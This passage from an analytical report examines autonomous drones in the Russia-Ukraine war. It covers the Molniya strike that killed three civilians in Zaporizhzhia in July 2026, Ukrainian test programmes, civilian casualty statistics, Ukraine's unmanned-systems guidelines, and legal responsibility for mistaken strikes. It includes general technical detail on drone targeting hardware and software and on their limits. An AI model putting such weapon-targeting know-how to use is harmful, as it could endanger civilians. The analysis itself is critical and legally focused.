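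Fedorov was more explicit. While still defence minister, he told the broadcaster TSN that the next step was cheap drones that "will search for targets and destroy them" (dev.ua, *Fedorov*, 2026). At the end of July, shortly after President Zelensky dismissed him, he told The New York Times that Ukraine had carried out test strikes on occupied Crimea with a drone that chooses its own targets and has no radio connection to a pilot (Kramer, *Political Turmoil Will Not Derail Killer Robot Program, Ousted Minister Says*, 2026). No factory was mass-producing it yet.

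If that description is right, nobody approves the particular target after launch. The description is much stronger evidence than Kokhanovskyy's story because it comes from a man who had just run the ministry, but he was no longer speaking for the government. He also told Kramer that if he went into business, he would look for a company with a promising new technology, and he named this weapon as an example.

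Fedorov didn't say what the drones attacked. Crimea has a large civilian population, so planners can't treat everyone there as an enemy. The method might still be defensible against something like a radar inside a military base, where a person has chosen the site and the software only has to find the object. Meduza wrote in August that there were no reports of deaths from these attacks. That may mean the drones were aimed at equipment, though deaths on a Russian base could easily go unreported.

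The best-documented tests, held in September 2026, were less of a change than they sounded. Seven companies took part, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones*. Each drone had to fly 2 kilometres, detect and acquire a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away, and hit it in "fully autonomous mode" after the pilot let go of the controls. A company passed if it hit the vehicle in two of three attempts. The ministry recommended the systems of the six companies that passed for procurement.

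A system that hits half the time has an even chance of passing such a test, so a pass is only modest evidence of reliability. It is even weaker evidence that the software can choose a target, because the ministry describes a single target vehicle and mentions no tractors, wrecks or friendly trucks that the drone had to leave alone.

The ministry states that a human still makes the decision to strike, so "fully autonomous" seems to refer to the drone's approach to the target, as it does with terminal guidance. OECD's *Ukraine Tests and Deploys AI-Guided Autonomous Drones in Military Operations*, an AI-generated entry in an incident database, describes the same drones as able to detect and strike moving targets autonomously and leaves out the human decision. A reader who saw only that entry could easily mistake the September tests for a repeat of Terminator mode.

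In October, Ukrainian soldiers were still saying that people make the decision to attack, according to Radio Europa Liberă's *Ucraina testează drone bazate pe IA* (2026). The head of The Fourth Law's test team told a reporter that month that humans select the target, according to NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026). Azhnyuk, the company's founder, told the same reporter that this kind of software can also be used "to choose a target autonomously".

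## The July 2026 strike in Zaporizhzhia: three civilians killed

Russia has already attacked a city with drones that reportedly choose their own targets. On 6 July 2026 one of its Molniya drones crashed into a wall near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, in south-eastern Ukraine, and exploded. The shrapnel killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men whom The Insider names as Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48.

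The main account is Kramer's *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (2026), an August report for The New York Times. Kramer spoke to drone experts, Ukrainian commanders and the forensic team that examined the wreckage. They said that Russian operators had programmed the drone to fly to that particular petrol station. Once it got close, its software was supposed to find the exact target, most likely propane tanks. The drone didn't reach its target because it failed to get round a nearby building.

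The Molniya is a small fixed-wing drone made of foam and plywood, which Russian volunteers first built in garages. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* dates the first reports of its use in combat to May 2024 and puts its initial price at about $300. The ordinary version has terminal guidance, which takes over only after an operator locks on to a target. The drones that investigators recovered in Zaporizhzhia had no link to an operator, so nobody could have locked on to a target after launch.

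### Evidence that nobody was steering

Ukraine says Russia had been testing such drones over Zaporizhzhia since May, according to Meduza. DSnews.ua's *Росія масово використовує автономні дрони "Молния"* (2026) reports that on 3 July, three days before the deaths, presidential adviser Serhii Beskrestnov warned that Russia had begun using them there on a large scale. The same month, TechRadar's *Autonomous AI Russian 'Molniya' drone could be using the Nvidia Jetson Orin* described a recovered Molniya that carried only a camera and a computer. At that point no independent laboratory had publicly identified the computer's chip.

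Kramer's newspaper later photographed the computers inside two recovered drones, and Nvidia confirmed that they were Jetson Orins. The table lists the main evidence for autonomy.

| Finding | What it suggests | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| No antennas | No pilot controlled the drones by radio | A drone that flies to a fixed point needs no antenna for a pilot either |
| No radio signals from a group of about six, including the fatal drone | None of them sent video to a pilot | A drone on a fibre-optic cable is silent too, though investigators would probably have found the cable |
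| A Jetson Orin | The drones could run recognition software | The computer may have handled only navigation |
| Stored images of the terrain | The drones found their way by camera | Following landmarks doesn't require software to choose a target |
| Code for recognising types of target, such as propane tanks | Software picked the object to attack | Planners may have marked one particular tank before launch |

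The code matters most, because everything else in the table is also consistent with a drone that navigates by camera to a point chosen in advance. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called the Nvidia module "the best proof" that Russia was experimenting with autonomous AI, but the module alone is weaker evidence than she suggests. The Insider reports that in August, Ukrainian military intelligence also found a Jetson Orin in a Russian S-71M cruise missile.

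Only Ukrainian officials have described the code, and they don't seem to have published it. They could read it because the Russians hadn't encrypted the module. Ukraine has reasons to present the drones as alarming, because it is at war with Russia and wants tighter controls on the chips that reach Russia. The officials showed reporters wreckage from two other drones, and Meduza points out that the fatal drone doesn't appear in the newspaper's article.

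That drone exploded, so it is unclear how much of its memory survived. If the investigators read the code from another Molniya, the case depends on whether the drone that exploded carried the same software. That is likely if both drones came from the same series of tests, but not certain. Still, this is far better evidence than Kokhanovskyy's account of the 2024 test near Chasiv Yar, because investigators have hardware to examine and the time and place of the strike are known.

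As with X-Drone's attacks on oil depots, the American directive might class the drone as semi-autonomous, because a person had picked a small group of tanks. But no person chose which tank to attack, if the investigators are right, and nobody could stop the attack after launch.

### The petrol station, the tank and the wall

People decided to send the drone to a petrol station, one of many that Russia has attacked. Ukrnafta (2026) reports that Russian attacks destroyed more than 30 of the company's stations in the first seven months of 2026. One attack near Kryvyi Rih killed a man, an eight-year-old boy and Tetiana Volkova, who worked at the station. A pilot controlling the Molniya would not have changed the order to attack a place where civilians buy fuel.

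The software was meant to choose the tank. A pilot with live video might have noticed people near the tanks and turned away, or waited for them to leave. But a pilot with orders to burn down the station might have carried on, having expected people to be there. It isn't clear that the software had chosen a target by the time of the crash. If the building hid the tanks from the camera, the drone may still have been searching for them.

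Hitting the wall was a flying error, and it determined where the explosion happened. A fixed-wing drone can't stop in midair. At a plausible speed of 100 km/h, it needs almost 50 metres to move 15 metres sideways, even in a steep turn, so it has to start turning nearly two seconds before it would hit the wall. Software trained to recognise propane tanks doesn't necessarily recognise a wall as an obstacle.

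A skilled pilot with good video would have been more likely to get round the building. That might have saved Bubynets, Svirin and Karpii, but the drone would then have carried on towards the propane tanks, where an explosion could have killed more people. Not sending the drone is the only change that would certainly have prevented the three deaths. They are poor evidence that software chose the wrong target, because a drone with ordinary terminal guidance could have hit the same wall after a person had chosen the tank.

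### Why software can't easily recognise a civilian

The software was apparently searching for tanks, and a program with no label for people treats a person in the picture as background, like a tree or a parked car. Nothing published suggests that the software misclassified Bubynets as a soldier.

Developers could add a label for people, as ordinary recognition programs already have one. But a box marked "person" doesn't show whether the person is a civilian. International humanitarian law protects civilians unless they take a direct part in the fighting, and it protects soldiers once they surrender or are badly wounded. Whether someone is protected therefore depends on what they do and on the situation around them, much of which may be outside the picture.

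| What the camera shows | A person whom the law protects | A lawful target | What might settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone lying still | A wounded soldier, or a civilian taking cover | A soldier waiting to fire | Watching for several minutes |
| Raised arms | A soldier surrendering | A soldier signalling to others | Whether the soldier has put down any weapon and what happens next |
| Two people loading a van | A family leaving home | Soldiers taking ammunition to a gun | Where the van came from and where it goes |
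| Someone digging | A villager in a vegetable garden | A soldier building a trench | A map and knowledge of the village |

Software can analyse movement over several frames, so it could interpret raised arms together with what the person does before and after. But it would need many labelled examples of people surrendering, which must be rare compared with film of soldiers walking along a tree line. A simple rule, such as sparing everyone lying down, wouldn't solve the problem either, because soldiers often drop to the ground under fire and the drone would spare much of an assault group.

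Distance makes this harder. With the wide 90° lens from the earlier calculation, a person half a metre across fills two pixels at 160 metres, barely enough to show that something is there. A drone at 100 km/h covers that distance in under six seconds. At 40 metres the person fills eight pixels, but the drone has only about a second and a half left before impact. People inside the petrol station's shop wouldn't appear at all.

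Some experts cited by Kramer argue that armies should in future be required to put AI in weapons, because a weapon that can check for people before it strikes is safer than an artillery shell. That could be true for some targets. A drone might search the area around a radar for people and dive into an empty field if it found any. It wouldn't need to identify civilians, because it would spare everybody. But this protects people only if the army launching the drone wants such a rule and accepts losing some attacks. At a petrol station during opening hours, the rule would cancel most attacks.

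### Civilians killed by drones with pilots

Human pilots have killed far more civilians than self-targeting drones are known to have killed, although keeping a person in charge is often presented as a protection for civilians. From the start of the full-scale invasion to the end of April 2025, at least 395 civilians died in short-range drone attacks and another 2,635 suffered injuries, according to UN News' *Short-range drone attacks deepen crisis on Ukrainian frontlines* (2025). The victims included people on public transport and in clearly marked ambulances. Pilots must have chosen the targets for almost all of those drones, because the first reports of Russian drones that chose their own targets date from the end of that period.

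Russian attacks on Ukrainian-held territory caused most of these casualties, 334 deaths and 2,353 injuries, according to Ukrinform's *Russian drones deliberately target civilians in frontline areas*, a report on the same UN findings. The other 61 deaths and 282 injuries occurred elsewhere, presumably mostly from Ukrainian drones in occupied territory. Human control hasn't prevented civilian deaths in Ukraine's attacks either, although the numbers are much smaller.

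The toll averaged about 10 deaths a month up to April 2025 and has since risen sharply. For the whole of 2025, UN News' *Ukraine* (2026) gives at least 580 killed and 3,000 injured, or about 48 deaths a month. In May 2026 short-range drones killed 64 people and injured 539, according to UN Ukraine's *Protection of Civilians in Armed Conflict — May 2026* (2026). In July they killed 111 and injured 710, a monthly record, according to Frontliner's *The drone sees its target* (2026).

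Both armies now fly many more drones than they did in 2022, so the rise in civilian casualties doesn't show that the average pilot has become more careless. Some pilots probably killed civilians by accident, because they mistook a family car for a military one or lost control of the drone at the last moment.

Other pilots must have seen whom they were attacking. On 22 May 2026 a Russian FPV drone hit the road beside a bus carrying mourners to a funeral on the outskirts of Sumy, killing one man and wounding nine others. Euromaidan Press' *Russian operator saw funeral procession in Sumy on his screen* argues that the attack was deliberate, because the drone was a type that operators control in real time. On the same day, Ukrainian prosecutors said they had documented more than 11,000 attacks on civilians with small drones since 2024. They may have overcounted, since they represent one side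 in the war, but even a small fraction of that number would be too many to dismiss as pilots' mistakes.

Human approval can stop an unintended attack, such as one on a school bus that software has labelled a military bus. It doesn't protect passengers whom the pilot wants to kill, or whose deaths the pilot's commander is willing to accept. Unlike software, a pilot can refuse an order, but judging by the UN's figures, pilots don't seem to refuse often enough to protect people near the front.

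All drones together also account for only part of the harm to civilians. UN News' *‘Hunted’ by drones* (2026) reports that June was the deadliest month for civilians since April 2022, with at least 293 killed. July was worse, with 437 killed by all weapons, and the three people in Zaporizhzhia were less than 1% of that total. In October at least 372 civilians died, twice as many as a year earlier, according to the UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine's *Protection of Civilians in Armed Conflict — October 2026* (2026). The July strike is unusual because it needed so little human involvement after launch, which could matter a great deal if Russia launches such drones by the thousand.

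### From the V2U to the Molniya

Russia had practised with another drone, the V2U. It carries up to 3 kilograms of explosive and flies 40 to 60 kilometres, according to CSIS, and its Jetson Orin computer runs YOLOv5, an older recognition program from the same family as the one many Ukrainian developers use. The V2U was probably the self-targeting drone in the reports from May 2025.

The V2Us that Ukraine recovered in June and July 2025 still had modems for the mobile phone network, while those recovered in October and November had none. Removing the modem made the drone immune to jamming of its control link, but also left operators unable to intervene.

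CSIS says that in May 2025 seven V2Us left their planned route after detecting a concentration of vehicles and civilians, circled above it and then attacked. CSIS treats this as a decision by the drones as a group. However, V2Us caught a month later could still communicate, so an operator may have redirected them. CSIS also infers from painted marks on the drones' wings that they may keep together by recognising each other by camera, but says it can't confirm this.

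According to CSIS, the V2U recognises vehicles, infrastructure and human activity by contrast, shape and motion "rather than semantic classification". That is an odd description of YOLOv5, which is designed to sort objects into labelled types. CSIS may mean that the software cannot determine what a vehicle is for or who is using it. Software that recognises a crowd by shape and movement alone cannot tell a queue at a market from a group of soldiers.

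A market seems to have been among the V2U's targets. OECD's *Russian AI Drone V2U Autonomously Attacks Civilians in Ukraine* (2025), an entry in the organisation's incident database, cites Ukrainian press reports from September 2025 that these drones had injured people at one. The entry's summary is machine-written and has little detail, so it is weak evidence that software chose the market. Bondar describes the Zaporizhzhia strike as the first documented case in which a Russian drone with such a system killed civilians. Dubow's *How Russia Developed the First Killer AI Drone* (2026) makes a broader claim for Russia in its title, but if Kokhanovskyy's story is true, Ukrainian drones had killed soldiers in this way two years earlier.

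Russia attacked petrol stations in Kharkiv with V2U drones in May 2026, according to Gwara Media (2026), so it was already using AI-guided drones against petrol stations before the Molniya strike on the one in Zaporizhzhia. Beskrestnov thinks Russia used the V2U to train the neural network it then put on the Molniya. This is plausible because the two drones have similar equipment.

Beskrestnov claims that Russia has overtaken Ukraine in this step from a trial to a cheap, mass-produced weapon. He says Ukraine used AI to find hidden targets in reconnaissance pictures before Russia did and has working prototypes of its own, but Russia was faster to put the software on attack drones. *Russia serially uses AI drones, Ukraine lags in scaling*, a summary of the same interview, adds that Russian developers had been collecting training data for several years. Beskrestnov says Ukraine lacks a suitable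 drone that it could produce in the tens of thousands. It has millions of FPV drones, so he presumably means a cheap fixed-wing drone with the Molniya's range.

Beskrestnov is probably right that Russia leads in using drones that find their own targets far from any pilot. Ukraine still seems to be ahead in terminal guidance, where a person chooses the target first. Beskrestnov examines a lot of Russian wreckage, but he also advises the Ukrainian government on technology and has a reason to urge it to move faster.

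His figures need more caution. On 7 July he told Radio NV that Ukraine was shooting down 30,000 Molniyas a month, according to NV's *Russia adding AI to Molniya drones, Shahed integration next* (2026). CSIS cites only about 2,200 launches of the Molniya-2, one of the main versions, in September 2025. Russia may have increased production greatly, or the two figures may count different things. Beskrestnov spoke of AI Molniyas "on all fronts", while Kramer still called the system experimental a month later. Nobody seems to have published how many Molniyas carry the system.

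### Why Russia accepts the mistakes

Nobody seems to have published an error rate for these drones either, and Russia may not know it. CSIS says only that Russia keeps developing the V2U in combat "despite resulting civilian casualties". Ukrainian units, by contrast, did not let software attack on its own because it made mistakes, according to Bondar.

Part of the difference is whom a mistake could harm. There are no Russian troops in Zaporizhzhia, so a Russian drone that attacks the wrong target there can't kill any. Ukrainian drones often operate close to Ukrainian infantry, and many people in occupied territory are Ukrainian citizens, whom Kyiv has strong reasons to protect.

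The low price of these drones would also make them attractive to an army that ignored the harm to civilians. A $300 Molniya with a $250 computer costs $550, excluding the reseller's profit and any better camera. Russia could buy about 90 of them for $50,000, which CSIS gives as the usual estimate for the price of one Lancet. If just three in a hundred hit an intended target, those 90 drones would destroy two or three targets, while the Lancet could destroy one at most. Ukraine would shoot down many of the others, and the rest would come down somewhere else, possibly on a street or a block of flats.

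Kramer reports that it isn't clear why Russia chose petrol pumps, propane tanks and military recruitment centres for its tests. Pumps and tanks look much the same from one station to the next, which would make them easy to reproduce in a simulator. Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, said the fatal drone had learned to track objects in virtual reality. It is also easier in a city to find out what happened to a drone that sends back no video. After the 6 July strike, Ukraine's emergency service posted pictures of the petrol station on Facebook, whereas the team behind the Chasiv Yar test had to send pilots to look for results. It would be a guess to say that this influenced Russia's choice.

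Ukraine has tested a drone in occupied Crimea that chooses its own targets, so its restraint has limits. Ukraine and Russia may differ as much in where they send such drones as in how many errors they accept. Software with the same error rate would endanger far more civilians at a petrol station than at a radar inside an air base, even when it hit the kind of target it was built to find.

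## Ukraine's guidelines on unmanned systems: who answers for a strike

Ukrainian military lawyers helped write a 26-page booklet of advice on where crews may use drones that choose their own targets, and on who answers for the result. Geneva Call published it in Ukrainian as *The Use of Unmanned Systems in Armed Conflicts* (2025) and in English as *Guidelines & Key Issues*. The organisation also trains Ukrainian soldiers in the law of war, according to Swissinfo's *How Ukraine’s army is learning to protect civilians*.

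### How far the guidelines bind

Of the four authors, Volodymyr Lubianychenko heads the legal department of Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces, and Oleksandr Pryzenko works in that department. Oksana Senatorova is a professor at the National Defence University, and Iurii Usmanov co-founded a centre for humanitarian law. Lawyers at the defence ministry advised them.

The booklet is a good guide to what military lawyers think, but it isn't an order. The Ukrainian text is labelled "methodical recommendations", the English one is recommended for "study and application", and neither names an order that adopts it. Geneva Call lists the booklet as training material on its *Resources* page. A pilot doesn't break the law merely by ignoring the booklet's advice.

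Many of the duties in the booklet bind soldiers anyway, because they come from treaties or Ukrainian law. The booklet is weaker than the law on legal review. Point 6.4 only recommends that each autonomous system undergo technical certification, a legal review and a check of its emergency shutdown before combat. Ukraine already has to carry out the legal review under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Any state that joins the treaty must determine whether using a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances.

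Article 36 doesn't mention software updates. But an update that adds minibuses to a drone's list of targets changes what the weapon attacks, so there is a good argument for reviewing the drone again. Ukrainian developers often replace their small recognition models, so a review that took months would be out of date before it was finished.

Official policy outside the booklet is unclear. The UNITED24 Media article that reported the defence ministry's ban on fully autonomous operation also said that Ukraine had no official policy or framework for deploying autonomous weapons. Both could be true if the ban is in internal rules that the ministry hasn't published.

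### Human control over an autonomous weapon

The guidelines define an autonomous unmanned system as one that, once activated, detects, identifies, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. Yet point 6.1.1 requires "meaningful human control" over both the choice of target and the moment of attack, and the launch checklist requires the operator to keep the final decision on engagement. A drone that waits for that decision does not fit the definition, so a unit that followed the guidelines literally could own an autonomous drone but not use it autonomously.

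The checklist requires a human to make the final decision, and an operator who can only veto an attack does not meet that requirement. Point 6.1.1 could be interpreted more loosely, because it gives the purpose of human control as preventing or stopping unlawful attacks, and an operator who watches a gun turret with a finger on the off switch could do that.

Point 6.2 of the guidelines says crews should keep autonomous systems out of densely populated areas except in cases of imperative military necessity, such as defence against attacks. That would cover a turret shooting at Shaheds over Kyiv. Elsewhere, the guidelines recommend a "controlled environment", where the unit knows how many civilians are present, can watch the area continuously and can intervene if something changes. They also recommend extra reconnaissance before each use.

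The ten quadcopters used near Chasiv Yar, in an attack that came before the guidelines, would have failed this test because nobody could watch through their cameras or call them back. Fedorov says Ukraine has tested a drone in occupied Crimea that also has no radio connection to a pilot. If his description is right, the drone can't meet the recommendation on intervention, but the guidelines have no legal force and couldn't be used to stop the tests.

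The checklist has ten points to settle before launch. Planners define the target, confirm it from two independent sources where feasible, look for protected sites nearby, weigh the likely harm to civilians, choose the munition and timing, and consult a legal adviser where required. The crew then checks the equipment, the emergency modes, the operator's control and the protection against jamming.

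If a crew had two minutes for all ten confirmations, it would have 12 seconds for each. But planners can do much of the work hours earlier, for instance by marking every hospital along a road. A superior commander can also authorise a launch without all the confirmations.

### What a drone should do when its link fails

Under point 6.5.2, an autonomous system that loses communication or control should switch to a safe mode, such as returning to base, shutting down or neutralising itself. The Ukrainian text omits "such as", and its third option is self-destruction rather than neutralisation. The main purpose of terminal guidance, however, is to continue the attack after the link fails.

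The definition mostly resolves this conflict. A drone that finishes its dive on a truck the pilot has marked did not select the truck, so it isn't an autonomous system in the booklet's sense and point 6.5.2 doesn't apply. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, likewise says in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) that "locking on" to a target someone has already defined does not in itself make a weapon autonomous.

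But the launch checklist covers every kind of drone and includes activating the emergency modes before launch. It doesn't specify what should trigger them. If losing the signal did, Russia could disable Ukrainian drones by jamming them. Under another point, crews should follow events in real time so that they can break off a strike, which they can't do if they lose the video feed.

The treaty is less strict. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires an attacker to cancel an attack if it becomes apparent that the target isn't a military one. But a pilot who has lost the video can't see anything new, just as a gunner can't call back a shell. Legally, the pilot must have had good grounds for the lock and been able to expect them to hold until impact. That is easier to argue for a lock at 400 metres than for one at 2,000.

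Having a person select the target beforehand also helps only while the drone is still following that target. The Lancet that swerved from an armoured vehicle into a pile of debris no longer was. A sensible rule would let a drone continue while its tracker holds the marked target and require it to break off when the tracker loses it. The American directive's 2012 text came close to this, but the Ukrainian guidelines have no such rule.

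Breaking off an attack can be dangerous too. An FPV drone with a 15-minute battery can't return after flying out for ten minutes, and one that does return brings live explosives back to its crew. One that shuts down falls wherever it is. Shutting down over an empty field is still much better than letting the drone search for another target, but over a village it may not be.

### One wrong strike

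Suppose a Ukrainian pilot is watching a supply road in occupied territory in late 2026. The software puts a box around a grey van and labels it a military vehicle. The pilot locks on from 800 metres, the link fails, and the drone hits the van 29 seconds later. The van was delivering bread, and the strike kills the driver and a passenger.

The Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court (ICC), makes it a war crime to intentionally direct an attack against civilians. Article 30 requires both intent and knowledge. A person intends a result if they mean to cause it or are aware that it will happen in the ordinary course of events. This pilot believed that the van was military, so the strike was almost certainly not a war crime. It would have been one if the pilot had watched the driver hand out bread to villagers, understood that the van was civilian and locked on anyway.

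A case is harder to judge when the crew doubted that the target was military. Under the guidelines, crews should hold off until they have verified a doubtful target. A pilot who suspects that a van is civilian and attacks it anyway is reckless, and Article 30 probably doesn't cover recklessness. However, in the case of Stanislav Galić, a general whose troops besieged Sarajevo, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that recklessness could be enough for the crime of attacking civilians.

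Article 438 of Ukraine's Criminal Code is vaguer than the Rome Statute. It names a few war crimes and then adds "other violations" of the laws and customs of war set out in treaties that bind Ukraine. Borene, Khekalo and colleagues (2025), in *Using Battlefield Evidence in Atrocity Crime Cases*, point out that this wording isn't limited to the most serious violations. They advise prosecutors to interpret the article in line with international law, which usually requires intent or knowledge.

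The Interagency Working Group's *Main Provisions of the Draft Law of Ukraine* (July 2026) would put that requirement into the Code. Intentionally attacking civilians, or launching an attack knowing that the harm to civilians will be clearly excessive, would carry 8 to 15 years in prison, or 10 years to life if someone dies. The draft's list of prohibited weapons includes poison gas and blinding lasers but not autonomous weapons, so using an autonomous weapon would not in itself be a crime.

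A careless pilot may still face punishment. The Criminal Code's separate chapter on military offences covers breaking the rules for handling weapons, and commanders can also impose disciplinary penalties. According to Borene and colleagues, the chapter also duplicates most of the war crimes in Article 438, usually with much milder sentences.

The pilot's commander has separate duties. Article 57 requires anyone who plans or decides on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target, and Article 87 requires commanders to prevent, stop and report violations. Article 86 holds superiors responsible if they knew, or should have known from the information they had, that a subordinate was committing a breach, and they did not do what they could to prevent or punish it.

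Article 28 of the Rome Statute makes a similar failure a crime, known as command responsibility. Ukraine added it to its Criminal Code as Article 31-1 in October 2024, according to the government's reply to the ICC Assembly of States Parties' *Implementing legislation questionnaire for States Parties* (2025). *Implementation of the Rome Statute in Ukraine*, by the Ukrainian legal group ULAG, warns that the new provisions may not apply to earlier events.

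Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a commander can be guilty only if a subordinate committed a crime. If the pilot made an honest mistake, there was no crime for the commander to prevent or punish. The software's error isn't a crime either, because software can't commit one. Even a commander who had read three reports of the software mistaking bread vans for military vans would not be guilty under this doctrine, although keeping the software in use without a warning would be a serious failure to take precautions.

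The commander's knowledge matters more when a drone selects its own targets. In the earlier supply road example, the software's looser setting flagged 16 military trucks and 10 civilian ones. If a commander sends ten drones and each attacks one of the flagged trucks at random, the chance that at least one hits a civilian truck is over 99%. A commander who knew those figures could hardly call such a strike an accident, and a prosecutor could argue that it was bound to happen in the ordinary course of events.

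A commander who had never seen an error rate would have a much better defence than one who had. This gives commanders a bad reason not to ask for the error rate. A proper legal review under Article 36 would help, because the reviewers would need that figure and could pass it on to the units.

The Ukrainian state is legally responsible for what its armed forces do, even if nobody meant to break the law. But a reasonable mistake made after proper precautions may not break the law, and then the bread driver's family could hold nobody legally responsible. The table shows how the outcome might change with the facts.

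| What investigators find | Pilot or operator | Commander | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pilot checked carefully and the van looked military | No crime | No crime | Probably no violation |
| The pilot accepted the label without checking | Probably no war crime; a lesser offence is possible | Possibly at fault for poor training or orders | Probably violated Article 57 |
| The pilot knew the van was civilian | War crime | Guilty if the commander ordered it, or should have known and failed to act | Responsible |
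| The software chose the van, and the commander knew it often chose civilian ones | Depends on what the operator knew | Possible war crime | Responsible |
| The software chose the van, and nobody had reviewed or tested it | Probably no war crime | Possibly at fault for using it | Violated Article 36 |

The table omits developers because the guidelines leave open whether they can be held liable. The guidelines include manufacturers among those whose share of responsibility is unclear, but list only operators, commanders and other military personnel as people who may be liable.

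It is unclear how often Ukrainian prosecutors bring such cases against their own drone crews. Proving what a pilot believed is difficult, and Borene and colleagues note that much of the evidence prosecutors need is on the battlefield or in occupied territory. The wrecked van and its witnesses would be behind Russian lines, so the best evidence available to Ukraine might be the drone's video up to the moment the link failed. The guidelines tell crews to record and keep such video, which could help clear or convict a pilot.

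A pilot who makes an honest mistake therefore runs little risk of a long prison sentence, so fear of prosecution is a weak explanation for why people still choose the targets. Better explanations are the duties to verify a target and to call off an attack that turns out to be wrong, and concern for Ukraine's reputation, which the guidelines mention.

### Seven years outside the ICC's reach

A trial at the ICC is even less likely for a Ukrainian crew, at least until 2032. The Rome Statute took effect for Ukraine on 1 January 2025. When it ratified the treaty, Ukraine declared under Article 124 that for seven years it would not accept the court's jurisdiction over war crimes "when it is likely that the crime was committed by its nationals", according to the UN's notice of the ratification. Officials called this a "compromise with the military", ZMINA (2025) reports. Ukraine doesn't seem to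 have withdrawn the declaration.

Lawfare reported that Ukrainian legal advisers argued the declaration removed the risk to their soldiers. Its legal effect is uncertain, however. Article 124 lets a new member opt out of the court's jurisdiction over war crimes committed by its nationals or on its territory. Ukraine opted out only for its nationals, because it wants the court to try Russians for crimes in Ukraine. The Atlantic Council's *Ukraine ratifies Rome Statute but must address concerns over ICC jurisdiction* found no consensus among lawyers on whether a state can opt out for its nationals alone.

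*Ukraine and Article 124 Rome Statute* (2025), a law journal article, also questions whether Ukraine can rely on Article 124, because the court's member states voted to delete it in 2015, although it is still in force. Ukraine had accepted the court's jurisdiction through earlier declarations, and *ICC Jurisdiction in Ukraine and Article 124* (Opinio Juris, 2024) examines whether those might still let the court hear war crimes cases against Ukrainians.

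Even if the declaration failed, the court would be unlikely to take up one mistaken strike. It hears only grave cases that national authorities are unwilling or unable to deal with properly. It has also lost members under American pressure, according to ABC News' *As Trump squeezes the International Criminal Court, more countries are leaving* (2026), and DSnews.ua reported that the United States imposed sanctions on it in October 2026. The declaration doesn't limit Ukraine's own courts, which can still try a Ukrainian pilot under Article 438.

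### Approval in seconds

Ukrainian officials present human approval as the main safeguard. According to Euromaidan Press, Danylo Tsvok (also spelled Tsvyok), the head of the defence ministry's AI centre, has said that Ukraine isn't building fully autonomous weapons and that a human makes the final decision. In an April interview with the Associated Press, carried by Newsday (2026), he said that "it's not about reaching 100% autonomy, it's about being efficient on the battlefield". He also said that the future belonged to autonomous systems. His remark about efficiency leaves room for more autonomy wherever it proves more efficient.

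Michael Carey, the president of the American Society for AI, considers human approval of every attack "effectively dead". The Lieber Institute, part of the US military academy at West Point, published his article, *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2026), as his personal view. Approving each attack requires a working link, enough time and an operator with attention to spare, and he argues that the war in Ukraine has undermined all three. He writes that an operator who approves a machine's targets in seconds is often "laundering the machine's judgment through a human signature" rather than exercising judgement.

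Carey wants commanders to make the important decisions before launch. They would choose which types of target a drone may attack and divide the battlefield into cells on a map. Each cell would have a risk rating, a limit on autonomy and an expiry time. In a cell with no civilians or friendly troops, a drone with the right certificate could choose targets by itself for, say, an hour. If it crossed into a cell with a hospital, it would switch to stricter rules without a radio signal, because it carries the map. When the hour ran out, it would drop to its most restrictive mode.

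Armies already use maps this way, marking no-fire areas and zones that open and close at set times. Carey's scheme would also leave investigators a better record than the test near Chasiv Yar did. If a drone hit the bread van, they could ask who had marked that stretch of road as free of civilians, when and on what evidence, and whether the software had met the requirements for its certificate.

Carey's criticism of hurried approval is fair, and the experiments on over-reliance support it, but it doesn't apply when operators have enough time to decide. The crew that attacked the warehouse at Borysivka had time to check a map and confer, and an army can give its operators more time by assigning them fewer targets. Carey also accepts that approving each attack still works with fibre-optic drones and wherever the enemy isn't jamming.

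Commanders can be rushed too. Suppose one officer is responsible for a stretch of front 10 kilometres wide and 15 deep, divided into 600 square cells 500 metres across. If the officer renewed every cell's rating once an hour, each would get six seconds of attention, no more than a rushed drone operator gives a target. Using cells 5 kilometres across would leave only six to rate, at ten minutes each, but near the front most of them would probably contain Ukrainian soldiers or civilians.

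Carey argues that commanders can make the cells large enough to review properly. But a larger cell's rating is less informative about any particular spot in it. He also expects AI to draft the ratings one day for people to approve, which could bring back the hurried approval he objects to.

The ICRC's position paper contains a strong reply to Carey's article, though its first version came out ten months earlier. The user of an autonomous weapon doesn't know which object it will strike, or exactly when and where, so they have to judge in advance whether every possible strike would be lawful. That judgement must cover the whole area for as long as the weapon is active, and allow for foreseeable changes. The ICRC thinks this is possible only under strict limits.

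Carey and the ICRC would probably both let a drone choose to strike a radar in an empty area during a short time window. A radar is military by nature, but a van becomes a military target only through its use, which the ICRC thinks software is poorly suited to judge. People are even harder to judge, because a soldier who was a lawful target at launch may be surrendering when the drone arrives. The ICRC therefore wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people and allow others only where no civilians are present. Carey would let a drone with a high enough certificate choose its own targets even in the cell with the hospital.

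The ICRC also wants these limits in a treaty. In November 2026, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing rules for autonomous weapons but did not decide whether they would be binding, as The Science Diplomat reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026).

The two approaches are compatible, and the Ukrainian guidelines already recommend both a controlled area and a person who can intervene. Carey's method might not change who chooses targets on the bread van's road. An accurate map would show that civilians use the road, and software that mistakes bread vans for military vehicles shouldn't be certified to choose targets there. A person would have to choose them, and if jamming cut the link before the drone locked onto a target, it would have to leave without attacking.
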